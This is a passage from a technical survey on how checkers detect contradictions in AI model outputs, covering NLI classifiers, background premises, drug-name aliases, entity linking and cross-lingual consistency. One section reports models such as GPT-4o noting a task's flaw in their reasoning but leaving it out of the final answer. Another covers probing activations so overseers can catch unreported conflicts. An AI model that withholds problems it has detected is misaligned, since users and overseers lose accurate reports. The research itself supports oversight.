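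Three leading classifiers nevertheless lost between 22 and 33 percentage points of accuracy compared with the original test. Since the sentences in each pair were otherwise identical, a classifier that relied on overlapping words would label them as agreeing, much as BLUE inferred that a billionaire tourist was a Russian cosmonaut. A fourth classifier, KIM, also used WordNet, a database of synonyms and opposites, and lost only about five points. KIM's smaller loss is good evidence that the others lacked the necessary premises. However, the comparison somewhat favours KIM because Glockner and colleagues took some of the replacement words from WordNet.

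Classifiers without such a database had learned background facts unevenly. In *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018), a new classifier called HBMP scored 65.1% on the same test and an older one, InferSent, scored 65.6%. HBMP was especially good at antonyms, while InferSent did well on drinks, musical instruments and planets. The researchers suspected that InferSent was fitted too closely to prominent examples in the training captions. Two checkers with almost the same score can therefore miss different contradictions, depending on which words appeared together in training.

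Some of the labels also depend on an assumption LoBue and Yates call "omniscience". A man can hold a saxophone and a guitar at once, so a caption that mentions the saxophone and one that mentions the guitar contradict each other only if each caption mentions everything he is holding.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The best language model that Chan and colleagues tested scored 94%, but on ordinary NLI pairs rather than swapped words. Current models have more trouble when no single word in one message conflicts with a word in the other.

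### Requests that can't be met together

*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to plan a quiet weekend trip with their wife and kids, then later asks it to add a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. These are requests rather than claims, but recognising the conflict takes the same kind of background premise, that such dinners and shows are usually for adults. The requests conflict only under the loose standard, because the couple could hire a babysitter.

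The researchers first looked for natural examples in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an AI model. They took 4,000 conversations and kept the 152 that a language model rated most suitable. Two annotators read these and found a few explicit changes of mind, but no implicit conflicts they could reliably identify. Either such conflicts are rare or the annotators missed them too.

The annotators therefore wrote the conflicts themselves. For each conversation, they recorded the user's goal and explained which earlier requirement the new message would violate. They then wrote the message without any wording that announced a change of plan, and three other people reviewed it. The test set has 300 conversations from three collections, and 127 of the conversations contain an implicit conflict. The written explanations, which are unusual in a test of this kind, let the researchers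 check whether a model had found the right reason as well as the right label.

Each model had to label the user's last message as normal dialogue, an explicit revision or an implicit conflict. Over the whole set, Kimi K2.6 recognised 55% of the implicit conflicts, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 43% and GPT-5.5 recognised 11%. The models often labelled missed conflicts as normal dialogue.

GPT-5.5's low score can't be due to ignorance alone. On the 60 conflicts from WildChat, it pointed out the problem in 18 when replying to the user, but chose the label "implicit conflict" for only 7. If the model that judged the replies was right, GPT-5.5 had the necessary premises for at least 11 conflicts that it labelled as something else. Four other models also did better when replying than when classifying, although most of the 16 did worse.

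The researchers also compared the annotators' explanations with those of four models. When a model's explanation left out the annotators' reason, its label was usually wrong, and when the explanation included that reason, the label was more likely to be right. This fits the idea that models miss conflicts because they don't retrieve the relevant premise. But it is weak evidence about the cause, since a model that misses a conflict for some other reason won't explain it either.

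Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest of the four models, sometimes gave the right reason but the wrong label. In the trip example, its output included the point that the new activities might be less suitable for children. It then treated the words "also add" as a sign that the user was extending the plan, and labelled the message normal dialogue.

Training on examples raised Qwen3.5-4B's recall on implicit conflicts from 12.6% to 82.2%. The researchers had a language model write conflicts into other conversations and trained Qwen3.5-4B on 2,487 of the resulting samples, 917 of which contained an implicit conflict. Each sample showed a fixed procedure: list the user's earlier requirements, including implied ones, list the new ones, compare them and then choose a label. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct labels and for naming the conflicting requirements, raised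 recall to 84.1%. The average precision over the three labels also rose, from 56% to 83%, so the model wasn't just flagging more messages.

A few thousand conversations can't have taught the model much about children, jazz or wine. It probably had most of the premises already and learned to write them out before judging. It must also have learned what these annotators count as a conflict, because the training samples followed the same definitions as the test. The researchers didn't measure how much each contributed to the improvement. The improvement also depended on careful labelling, since the trained model's recall was only 24.4% when they skipped the step that checked whether each pair of requirements conflicted.

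### Unknown, unrecalled and unreported

Suppose that a checker labels the two claims about the iron sample "neutral". It may not know the melting point of iron. It may know it and answer correctly when asked, but not think of it while reading the claims. Or it may recall the melting point, notice the conflict and leave it out of the answer because the user asked about something else. All three failures look the same to somebody who sees only the verdict. (A checker can also recall every premise and fail to combine them, which is a bigger risk when the conflict takes several steps.)

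A few extra questions can separate these causes. If the checker gives the wrong melting point when asked for it directly, someone has to supply the fact. If it gives the right one but still calls the claims compatible, it may help to have it list relevant facts before judging, as in the training of Qwen3.5-4B. If it calls the claims incompatible when asked but doesn't report the contradiction during ordinary work, the instructions need to change. The melting point question should go in a separate conversation, because it may remind the checker of the fact.

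In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this last kind of silence in models that work with images. They collected 654 images, each paired with an instruction that looks reasonable but has a hidden flaw. In 272 of the pairs, the image is a web page, slide or poster that contradicts itself, and the task depends on the contradictory details. For example, a shop's page might advertise a "MAC lipstick" but give the brand as "Petansy" further down, which is a contradiction only if a lipstick has one brand. In another 158, the task is physically impossible or dangerous in the scene shown, for instance because an object is too large or too heavy. The remaining instructions refer to missing objects or could apply to more than one object.

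The table gives results for the contradictions and the infeasible tasks. Yan and colleagues first gave the models only the image and the instruction. They then asked directly whether the page contained an inconsistency or whether the task was possible. In a separate test, the models wrote their reasoning and their answer in marked sections, and another model scored whether each section showed recognition of the flaw.

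| | o3, contradictions | o3, infeasible tasks | GPT-4o, contradictions | GPT-4o, infeasible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw raised without being asked | 25% | 42% | 32% | 32% |
| Flaw recognised when asked directly | 75% | 78% | 29% | 90% |
| Lead of reasoning over final answer | 35 points | 0 points | 38 points | 20 points |

Asking directly helped o3 a lot in both categories. When asked directly, GPT-4o identified most of the infeasible tasks as infeasible, but it often went along with them when given the task. Asking directly didn't help GPT-4o at all with the contradictions, even though it identified at least 38% of them in its reasoning while working on the task. One likely explanation is that the task led it to the conflicting details, whereas a general question about the page required it to find them itself. Direct questions can therefore also fail to reveal knowledge that a checker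 has.

The scores for direct questions probably overstate the models' ability, because every case contained a flaw and a model that always reported one would have scored 100%. o3 asked the user a clarifying question in only about 14% of cases when asking was optional. When the models had to ask one before doing anything else, o3 asked about the hidden flaw in 94.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 96.3%. This shows that the models could usually identify the flaw once they had to ask about something. But this test also included no sound requests, so it doesn't measure how often the models would raise imaginary problems.

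The gap between reasoning and answer is the clearest evidence that models leave out conflicts they have detected. Across all four categories, GPT-4o recognised the flaw in 40.9% of its reasoning sections but only 17.7% of its answers. The four open models had almost no such gap, so their misses must have happened earlier. Yan and colleagues think that training to be obedient or safe leads the stronger models to suppress what they have detected, but they didn't compare versions of a model with and without such training. Alternatively, a model that has just described the problem in a visible reasoning section may simply not repeat it in the answer. Consistent with this, GPT-4o's answers recognised flaws half as often in this format as in the ordinary one (17.7% against 35.4%).

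A general instruction to be cautious and question requests helped somewhat, raising the overall scores of o3 and GPT-4o by about 15 points each. Newer models may behave differently.

### Looking for a signal inside the model

If a model notices a conflict but doesn't report it, an overseer might still be able to tell from the model's internal activity. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) made a first attempt at this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Lee took 17 philosophical cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and wrote five versions of each. One version was a coherent statement on the same topic, such as "a square is drawn inside a circle". The model had to label all 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined.

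It gave the expected label to 55.3% of the 85 statements. It labelled 58 of them paradoxes, including half of the 24 contradictions. If the three labels other than "coherent" are combined, it flagged 63 of the 68 problematic statements but also 10 of the 17 coherent ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two groups, was 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5.

Lee then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a label from a model's internal activations. He recorded the activations just before the model began its answer, and tested each probe only on cases that it hadn't seen in any wording. The best probe separated coherent from problematic statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, while classifiers that used only the statements' length or wording reached at most 0.54. The activations seemed to contain more information about coherence than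 the model's answers did, but the comparison favored the probe, because Lee trained it on the correct labels and tried 35 depths in the network, while the model had only a short description of each label.

The result is preliminary for other reasons too. There were only seventeen cases, and the coherent statements were always the control versions, so the probe may have detected some other difference between the controls and the rest. Lee also didn't alter the activations to see whether the model's answers changed, so the model may not use this information. The examples he lists don't depend on facts such as the melting point of iron. Finding a signal for conflicts of that kind would require a similar experiment with physical claims, including pairs for which the model is known to lack the necessary fact.

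## What happens when two answers call the same thing by different names?

A checker with detailed information about a substance can still miss a conflict because two answers use different names for it. Suppose an AI model summarises a patient's records twice, writing "the patient took no acetaminophen" in one summary and "the patient took paracetamol at noon" in the other. The summaries conflict because acetaminophen is the American name for the painkiller that most of the world calls paracetamol. Different names for the same thing are called aliases.

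In logical notation, with p for the patient and ∃t for "there is a time t", the claims are:

¬∃t Took(p, acetaminophen, t)

Took(p, paracetamol, noon)

The background premise is that acetaminophen = paracetamol. It lets a solver rewrite the second claim as Took(p, acetaminophen, noon), which the first claim rules out. The contradiction also depends on two assumptions implicit in the notation: that both claims are about the same patient, since both use p, and that the first claim covers noon, since t can be any time. If a nurse wrote the first claim at eleven, the claims are compatible.

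### The two drug names in a typical checker

A typical checker splits each answer into separate claims, searches for pairs that might conflict, and judges each pair. Each of these steps can go wrong if the checker fails to link two names for the same thing.

Splitting a summary into claims can separate a claim from the information that two names mean the same thing. The second summary might explain that paracetamol is the same drug as acetaminophen. The splitter makes this explanation a separate claim, so a checker that sees only two claims at a time doesn't see it when comparing a claim about paracetamol with one about acetaminophen. If the summary says "she took it at noon", the claim may not even include the drug's name.

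Readers often rely on such links to the surrounding text. Mirkin, Dagan and Padó (2010), in *Assessing the Role of Discourse References in Entailment Inference*, examined 120 pairs from the fifth RTE challenge in which a sentence from a news document supports a hypothesis. In 44% of the pairs, a reader had to connect an expression in the sentence with something mentioned elsewhere, and in another 28% doing so helped but wasn't necessary. One sentence mentions a moon orbiting "Xena", while its hypothesis is about "2003 UB313". Both are early names for the dwarf planet Eris, and a reader can either know that they refer to the same object or work it out from the rest of the text. For more than a quarter of the expressions, the researchers had to look in a different document. The study covered support rather than contradiction, but a checker needs the same links to find a conflict.

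The search step can fail even if both claims are intact. A search by shared words scores "the patient took paracetamol at noon" no higher than "the patient took ibuprofen at noon", and it may score an irrelevant claim that a relative is allergic to acetaminophen higher. AuContraire, which pairs statements by subject and relation phrase, could match the original two claims, but not if the first were "acetaminophen was withheld". A search by meaning should handle well-known drug names, but it will probably do worse with rare ones, such as a company's code for an experimental drug.

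Acetaminophen and paracetamol are the same drug, so "The patient took no acetaminophen" contradicts "The patient took paracetamol at noon" but not "The patient took ibuprofen at noon." Because the two pairs differ only in the drug name, a checker without background knowledge of the drugs has no basis for labeling them differently. If it calls both neutral, it misses a contradiction, and if it calls both contradictory, it raises a false alarm. A solver without the alias reports that both pairs are consistent, because it can treat all three names as different drugs.

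Current language models almost certainly know that acetaminophen is paracetamol, but their answers switch between names depending on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental-health treatments that language models recommend, includes an exploratory count of brand and generic names for three drugs. Among answers that mentioned lisdexamfetamine, a drug for ADHD, 67% of those to clinicians and 85% of those to patients used its brand name, Vyvanse.

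Many of these answers gave both names, which makes them easier to check. The published counts imply that if a clinician's answer about lisdexamfetamine were paired at random with a patient's, the two would share no name for the drug about 12% of the time. For sertraline (Zoloft) and aripiprazole (Abilify), the figures would be about 2% and 1%. A checker that compares names literally would therefore work well for some drugs and poorly for others.

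### Merging too little and merging too much

A checker that treats two names for one thing as different things can miss a real conflict, as with the two drug names. The opposite error is to treat two things as one because they share a name. "Georgia has a president" and "Georgia is led by a governor" are compatible if one is about the country and the other about the US state, but a checker that treats both as the same place may report a contradiction.

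A checker that doesn't know two names refer to the same thing can also report a contradiction where there is none. Suppose one summary says that the only drug the patient took was acetaminophen, while another says that it was paracetamol. The summaries agree, because these are two names for the same drug, but a checker that treats them as different drugs will conclude that the summaries conflict.

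A text that merges two people with the same name can look correct if their details fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of "Dick Hanley" written by Llama-2-13b-chat, an open language model. It says Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man in American football, both called Dick Hanley. One person could have lived from 1936 to 1970, so nothing in the biography looks wrong. FActScore, a widely used measure of factual accuracy, splits a text into claims and checks each one separately against Wikipedia. It gave the biography 100% because each claim was supported by at least one of the two men's pages.

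### Are the two values different?

A conflict that depends on a functional relation, such as the one over Mozart's birthplace, also needs the premise that the two values are distinct. If R is functional, the general pattern is:

R(a, b), R(a′, c), a = a′, b ≠ c

These four statements can't all be true. Here a and a′ are the two mentions of Mozart, b is Salzburg, and c is Vienna. Some programs lack the premise Salzburg ≠ Vienna unless someone writes it down.

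OWL is the Web's standard ontology language, a formal language for describing things and their relations so that programs can draw inferences. It doesn't assume that different names always denote different things (the unique-name assumption). This makes sense on the Web, where organisations often use their own names for the same city or person. If an OWL reasoner (a program that draws these inferences) is given the statements that Mozart was born in Salzburg, that he was born in Vienna and that a person has only one birthplace, it infers that Salzburg and Vienna are the same place instead of reporting a contradiction.

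The mistake then spreads to other facts. If the database also records that Beethoven died in Vienna, the reasoner infers that he died in Salzburg. It finds a contradiction only if someone states that the two cities are different or adds facts that imply it. Dates and numbers don't need this extra step. OWL treats 1997 and 1883 as different values by definition, so a person with both as birth years produces a contradiction.

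A reasoner that makes the unique-name assumption finds the Mozart conflict immediately, but it has other problems. The table compares both kinds of reasoner on three pairs of claims. Both have the rule that a person has one birthplace, but neither has information about which names are aliases.

| Claims | Correct verdict | Without the unique-name assumption | With the unique-name assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
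| Mozart was born in Salzburg / in Vienna | Contradiction | Infers that Salzburg is Vienna | Contradiction |
| A man was born in Constantinople / in Istanbul | Compatible | Infers, correctly, that they are one city | False alarm |
| The patient took no acetaminophen / took paracetamol | Contradiction | Missed | Missed |

In the last row, a person can repair the reasoner without the unique-name assumption by adding the alias. The other reasoner would treat the alias as a contradiction, because it already assumes the two names denote different drugs. A practical system can make the unique-name assumption only for carefully chosen lists, such as a list of cities in which each city appears once. Z3, the solver in the chain-of-thought checker by Feng and colleagues, works like OWL here, since two ordinary constants may denote the same thing unless the input rules this out.

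### How a model's answers change with the name

Aliases also affect the model being checked, which may answer correctly under one name and incorrectly under another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured this using Wikipedia's redirects, which take a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article "The New York Times". They treated the article's title as the standard name and the redirect's title as an alternative, then asked 13 language models the same factual questions under both names. For example, they asked for the occupation of David Guetta and of Jack Back, a pseudonym of his. The correct answer was the same for both, so any change in a model's answer was due to the name. The dataset has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of names.

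In a pilot with Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, changing the name in the question changed whether the answer was right in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. This understates the effect, because the researchers counted a pair as consistent when the model was wrong under both names, which happened in almost half of the pairs. Their counts imply that when Pythia was right under the canonical name, it was wrong under the other name about 40% of the time. In 608 pairs, it was right only under the alternative name. For example, Pythia said that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly answered soccer when the question called him Pepillo II.

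All 13 models in the main test changed some of their answers. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B but no current leading model, so the results don't show how often the best models would change their answers.

Different answers about the same person can both be true. Pythia called David Guetta a DJ and his alias, Jack Back, an actor, and a man can be both. But if it had given the two names different birthplaces, an overseer who knew the alias would have caught an error. Asking a question under several names is therefore an easy way to check consistency. The overseer needs a list of aliases from somewhere other than the model, because a model that treats Guetta and Back as two people may also fail to detect a conflict between its answers.

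Changes in spelling, capital letters and accents affected the answers least. Alternative names and abbreviations affected them most, and Nishida and colleagues found initialisms such as "NYT" especially difficult. They did not test why, but their other results help to narrow down the explanations:

- **Lost clues.** "The New York Times" contains a city and a word common in newspaper titles, while "NYT" has neither. The researchers suggest that long names work better because they keep such clues, and this seems the most likely reason.
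- **Several meanings.** One set of initials can stand for many things. However, the researchers had removed alternative names that exactly matched the English name of another entry in Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Ambiguity therefore probably explains less here than it would in ordinary text.
- **Rarity.** Models did better when the specific name was common in their training text and when the thing itself was often mentioned under any name. For Pythia's answers under alternative names, both correlations were weak after controlling for the other (0.06 and 0.15). Facts learned under one name seem to carry over partly to others.
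- **Not recognising the alias.** When the researchers asked Pythia directly whether such names matched, it confirmed 49.5% of the true initialisms and 46.1% of the true long names. It was no worse at recognising initialisms, so this doesn't explain why they were harder.

Pythia would also be very unreliable for identifying aliases. Across all types of names, it confirmed only 33% of true pairs and rejected 71% of false ones. These rates average 52%, and guessing would average 50%.

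### Whether models represent two names as one thing

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, looked for aliases in the internal activations of five models, the newest being Llama-3 8B. They recorded each model's activations for mentions of people, places, organisations and other named things in about 160,000 sentences. They then tested whether the activations for mentions of the same thing were close together and separate from those for other things, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation.

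Averaged over easy and hard cases, the models scored 0.66 to 0.8 on things with several names. On names that can refer to several things, they scored 0.8 to 0.9. The researchers warn against comparing these two ranges because they grouped the data differently for each test. Scores fell sharply when the names for the same thing were most dissimilar. Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

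Context helps the models separate things with the same name. In Llama-2 7B, the activations for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the input but clearly separate by the eighth layer. However, the researchers had compressed the activations with a method that uses the correct labels. The scores therefore show that the activations contain information about identity, but not that the model uses it when comparing two claims.

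Sakata and colleagues also tested whether the name used for an organisation affected the model's answers. They asked Llama-2 7B to complete sentences about when organisations were founded and where they have their headquarters. The most common completion accounted for 71% of answers on average for 20 organisations whose alternative names looked similar, and 39% for 20 whose alternative names looked very different. The researchers attribute the gap to confused representations. Organisations with very different names may also be more obscure, so the model could be guessing whichever name it is given.

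### Why trained classifiers assume one situation

Classifiers trained on NLI data tend to make the opposite mistake and assume that two texts are about the same thing. In the corpus of Bowman and colleagues, both captions in a pair describe the same photo. All five annotators labeled the pair "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and "A man is driving down a lonely road" a contradiction. Without the shared photo, the captions are almost certainly about two unrelated scenes, so the right label is neutral.

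Such data contains no pairs of captions about different photos, so a classifier trained on it learns that "neutral" means "might also be true of this photo", not "about something else". It can therefore score well in training by treating different details as a contradiction, without checking whether the two texts have the same subject.

Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, tested these classifiers on fact-checking. They took claims from two fact-checking datasets, searched Wikipedia for related passages and had a classifier called RoBERTa compare each claim with each sentence. Their test set, RefNLI, is a random sample of the pairs in which the sentence came from the wrong article but RoBERTa still said it supported or contradicted the claim. The researchers labelled 1,143 of these pairs themselves. Only 66 were real contradictions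 and 37 were real cases of support, while 905 were neutral. They labelled the other 135 ambiguous because the right answer depended on what a name or pronoun referred to.

They then tested Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with eight examples in its prompt, and several versions of the language model T5 that they had trained as NLI classifiers. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates, which leave out the ambiguous pairs.

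| Checker | Contradictions found (of 66) | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on five NLI datasets | 61 | 326 | 16% | 92% |
| T5 trained on photo captions only | 62 | 676 | 8% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 39 | 67 | 37% | 59% |

The version trained only on photo captions labelled almost three-quarters of the pairs as contradictions. This is good evidence that the training assumption causes false alarms, since that dataset applies the assumption most strictly. The researchers think another dataset, ANLI, applies it least. Training on ANLI alone gave 19% precision and 91% recall, although the datasets also differ in many other ways. In one false alarm, RoBERTa wrongly labelled a claim about coal in Wales and a sentence about rare-earth elements in an unnamed place as a contradiction.

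Gemini, an old model, raised far fewer false alarms but missed 27 of the 66 contradictions. One possible reason for the misses is that it was less likely to treat two texts as having the same subject.

The choice of pairs in RefNLI affects both precision and recall. Every pair was either one that RoBERTa had misclassified or one of the few real matches from a wrong article, so precision would probably be higher in ordinary use. The high recall is also misleading, because RefNLI contains no contradictions that RoBERTa had labelled neutral, and the search had selected passages that shared words with the claim. Both steps tend to remove conflicts between texts that use different names. A recall of 92% on RefNLI is therefore poor evidence that a classifier would detect the conflict in the paracetamol example.

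In one of the ambiguous pairs, the claim is that Sabbir Khan made his debut as a director in 2001. In the Wikipedia sentence, "he" made his directorial debut in 2009 with *Kambakkht Ishq*. Anyone who knows that Khan directed this film can see the contradiction. The researchers' guidelines allowed them to use common knowledge and even web searches, but not to make too many inferences. Another annotator might reasonably have looked up the director and changed the label.

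The researchers also examined 1,000 NLI pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Half of the pairs were photo captions. In just under half of the 1,000 pairs, it was unclear whether the two texts had the same subject. Chen and colleagues argue that this partly explains why annotators disagree. They also write that votes for "contradiction" and "neutral" separate more clearly when the subject is clear, but the correlations in their table suggest the opposite, so this second claim needs another check.

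### Can linking the names solve the problem?

One fix is to change the training data. Chen and colleagues removed pairs labelled as support or contradiction if the two texts shared 15% or less of their combined distinct words. They suspected that many of these labels were correct only if both texts were assumed to describe the same situation, as with the race car and the lonely road. False alarms on RefNLI fell from 326 to 220, but the classifier found five fewer contradictions.

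The filter may also make aliases harder to learn. "No acetaminophen was given" and "she swallowed two paracetamol tablets" have no words in common, so the filter would remove this pair even though they contradict each other. The researchers didn't test how the filtered classifier handled aliases.

A more direct repair is entity linking, in which a program matches each name in a text to an entry in a database. The checker can then replace every alias with the entry's standard name, a step known as canonicalisation. If both drug names match the same entry, a search can find both claims, and a solver can derive the conflict. Linking also helps when two people share a name, since the two Dick Hanleys have separate entries.

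Chiang and Lee used linking to correct FActScore. Their version groups all the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia article that best fits the group, and checks the claims against that article alone. They tested it on biographies of people with common names, each shared by 4.6 people on average. When human annotators did the grouping and linking, the scores of two open models, Llama and Tulu, fell by 8% to 16%. The score of one biography of the historian John Hemming, which included details from two other men of that name, fell from 100% to 71%. An automatic version gave reasonable estimates, but a mistake in the grouping would carry over to every claim in the group.

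Automatic linking has sometimes done little good. Several teams building early RTE systems replaced pronouns and other references before comparing the texts. Mirkin and colleagues report that the results were inconclusive, with a small loss in one evaluation of this step and an insignificant gain in the other, and that some replacements were wrong. They suspected that the software was unreliable and that the test pairs rarely needed such links. Today's software is better, but a wrong link still does more damage than a wrong judgment about a single pair. If a linker merges the records of two patients called John Smith, the checker may report every difference between them as a conflict.

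Canonicalisation also needs a reliable list of aliases. Wikipedia's redirects can supply aliases, but not every redirect is one. For example, a book's title may redirect to the article about its author, so a checker that accepted every redirect as an alias would treat the book and its author as the same thing. Nishida and colleagues therefore selected 33 kinds of redirect by hand.

Brand names cause a subtler problem because they aren't exact aliases for drugs. A patient who took Vyvanse took lisdexamfetamine, but a patient who took lisdexamfetamine may have taken a generic version. So "the patient took no lisdexamfetamine" contradicts "the patient took Vyvanse", but "the patient took no Vyvanse" is consistent with "the patient took lisdexamfetamine". A checker that replaces both names with "lisdexamfetamine" wrongly reports a contradiction in the second case too. It needs a rule that taking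 Vyvanse implies taking lisdexamfetamine, but not the reverse. The same kind of one-way rule is needed whenever one name covers only part of what another covers.

Events are even harder to match, because most have no name or database entry. If one report says a mining accident killed 12 people and another says 30, a checker has to decide from the place, date and circumstances whether there was one accident or two. Almost a quarter of the expressions that Mirkin and colleagues had to link were verb phrases, many of which described events. A list of aliases can't help with these, and it may also be incomplete for names in other languages and for the ambiguous names common on the Web.

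When it is uncertain whether two terms refer to the same thing, the checker can report the conflict along with the assumption that they do. For the two film debuts, it could report that the claims contradict each other if "he" is Sabbir Khan. A person can then look up who directed the film, which takes much less time than comparing all the claims again.

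## Can a checker find contradictions between answers in different languages?

A model can tell English and Korean speakers different things about the same drug, and a list of the drug's English names may not include its Korean one. A model might also say in English that a company has its headquarters in London, and in Spanish that the company "tiene su sede en Madrid". To derive the contradiction, a checker needs the same kinds of premises as for Mozart's two birthplaces, plus the premise that "tener su sede en" means "to have its headquarters in".

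### How one model comes to give two answers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, describe how a model trained mostly on English may answer a question in another language. It maps the name in the question to an internal concept shared between languages, retrieves the fact, and then expresses the answer in the language of the question. Each step can fail:

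- **The name isn't matched.** The model doesn't connect the Japanese name "フランス" with its concept of France, so it can't use what it learned about France from English text.
- **The fact isn't retrieved.** The model recognises the name but doesn't find the fact, perhaps because it never learned it. It may then guess differently in each language.
- **The answer is lost in expression.** von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, examined the layers of OLMo 2 7B, an open model trained mainly on English. For a Spanish question whose answer was London, the later layers ranked "London" high but "Londres" low.

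The last failure doesn't always cause a contradiction. If the model writes "London" in a Spanish sentence, the city is still right, and only a checker that compares spellings would flag it. The answers do contradict each other if the model names a different city because that city's Spanish name ranks higher.

Liu and colleagues tested how much depends on names by giving 12 open models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, 2,619 facts in 17 languages and having each model translate the two names in every fact. When a model couldn't translate either name in either direction, it gave the right answer in both languages less than 10% of the time. But the better models rarely failed all four translations. Gemma 3 12B failed to give two right answers in about 127,000 of 356,000 combinations of a fact and a language pair, but it failed all four translations in only about 1,000. A total failure to match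 names can therefore explain at most 1% of its failures. For the smallest OLMo model, the limit is 46%. Partial failures may matter more than these figures suggest, because the test counts one successful translation out of four as a match.

Adding the subject's English name to the question made every model more consistent. The researchers asked in Japanese for the capital of "フランス (France)" instead of "フランス". On a consistency scale from 0 to 1, OLMo 2 13B rose from 0.39 to 0.55 and Gemma 3 12B from 0.78 to 0.83. Replacing the original name with the English one helped less, and lowered the smallest OLMo model's score from 0.27 to 0.24. OLMo 2 13B could usually translate at least one of the names, so the English name probably does more than identify the subject. It may also prompt the model to use facts it learned in English.

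### Answers that should differ

Answers that differ between languages can both be correct. The chess champion Boris Spassky was a Soviet citizen and later became a French one, so a model that gives his citizenship as "the Soviet Union" in English and "Francia" in Spanish hasn't contradicted itself. Citizenship isn't a functional relation, since a person can have more than one. Manev (2026) deliberately included such cases in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, a study of how a model's answers shift with the language of the question.

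In other cases, the language of a question implies a place. Manev also wrote questions about everyday customs, such as when "you" sit down to dinner. The Spanish choice was 9:30 or 10 PM, and the English one was 6:30 or 7 PM. Both can be correct, the first for a person in Madrid and the second for a person in Manchester. To avoid a false alarm, a checker has to supply the missing place, or the overseer has to name it in the question.

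### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure is whether the model's top answers in two languages match. Liu and colleagues use a stricter one. They take the facts that a model gets right in at least one of the two languages and count the share it gets right in both, so an error shared by both languages doesn't count as agreement. This is sensible for measuring knowledge, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining answers contradict each other.

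RankC, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how similarly a model ranks the same candidate answers in different languages. It calculates the overlap between the top one, the top two and so on, with more weight on the top places. If the English ranking is London, Paris, Rome and the Spanish ranking is París, Londres, Roma, the first places differ but the top two contain the same cities. The model gets partial credit, even though its two answers, London and París, may contradict each other.

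Manev instead asked each question ten times per language at each of two randomness settings and compared how often each answer came up. First, GPT-5.1 converted the answers into standard English names. The Jensen–Shannon distance between two such distributions, P and Q, is:

JSD(P, Q) = √[½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x))]

Here M(x) is the average of P(x) and Q(x), and each sum runs over all the answers. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

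Suppose the model is asked ten times in each language about Spassky's citizenship. In English it answers "Soviet" eight times and "French" twice, and in Spanish it answers "Soviet" twice and "French" eight times. Each answer's share, averaged over the two languages, is 0.5. The first sum is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.278, and the second is the same by symmetry. The distance is √0.278, or about 0.53.

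Both answers about Spassky are true, but two conflicting birthplaces with the same counts would also give a distance of 0.53. If the model gave the same wrong birthplace every time in both languages, the distance would be 0.

Manev tested four models in six languages and found average distances from 0.126 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.282 for Bulgarian and Korean. Occupation had the highest average of any relation (0.405) and capital the lowest (0.125). A person can have several occupations, but a country usually has one capital, so much of the measured disagreement is probably between compatible answers.

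With only ten answers per language, chance can also produce some of the distance. If one answer comes up seven times in one language and five times in the other, and a second answer makes up the rest, the distance is already 0.17. Manev argues that the differences are systematic because the pattern was the same at both randomness settings. Comparing two batches of answers in the same language would show how much of the distance is due to chance.

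### What translation does to a conflict

A checker that works in one language must first translate the answers, and a translation error can hide a real conflict or create a false one. The German word "Billion" means "trillion" in English. Suppose the German answer gives a country's debt as "eine Billion Euro" and the English answer gives it as a billion euros. If the translator renders "Billion" as "billion", the two answers appear to agree and the checker misses the contradiction. If the English answer had been a trillion euros, the same mistake would have caused a false alarm.

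Standardising the answers carries similar risks. Manev's procedure kept only the first answer when a model listed several, so an English answer of "Soviet and French" would become "Soviet Union" and appear to differ from a Spanish answer of "Francia". Manev asked the models for a single answer, which makes such cases less common, but an overseer who compares ordinary answers can't count on each one being a single answer.

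The translated text alone doesn't show that anything went wrong. A person who reviews a flag therefore needs the original answers too.

### Checkers that are weaker in some languages

Leaving the answers in their original languages avoids translation errors, but the checker may not judge all languages equally well. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata and made four false versions of each by swapping the subject or object. They put all 2,500 statements into eight languages, making 20,000 in total, and asked five models whether each was true or false.

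Llama 3.1 8B accepted most Korean statements whether or not they were true. It accepted 88% of the true statements and rejected only 30% of the false ones, which the researchers made by replacing the object with a related one. In German, it accepted 85% of the true statements and rejected 58% of the false ones. A test with only true statements would have made Llama look slightly better in Korean than in German.

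These rates imply that Llama accepted both the true and the false version of at least 58% of the facts in Korean and at least 27% in German. If the relation is functional, accepting both is a contradiction within one language. If it isn't, both could be true, because Park and colleagues counted a statement as false when it was missing from Wikidata, which is incomplete. That problem affects every language equally, so it can't explain the gap between German and Korean.

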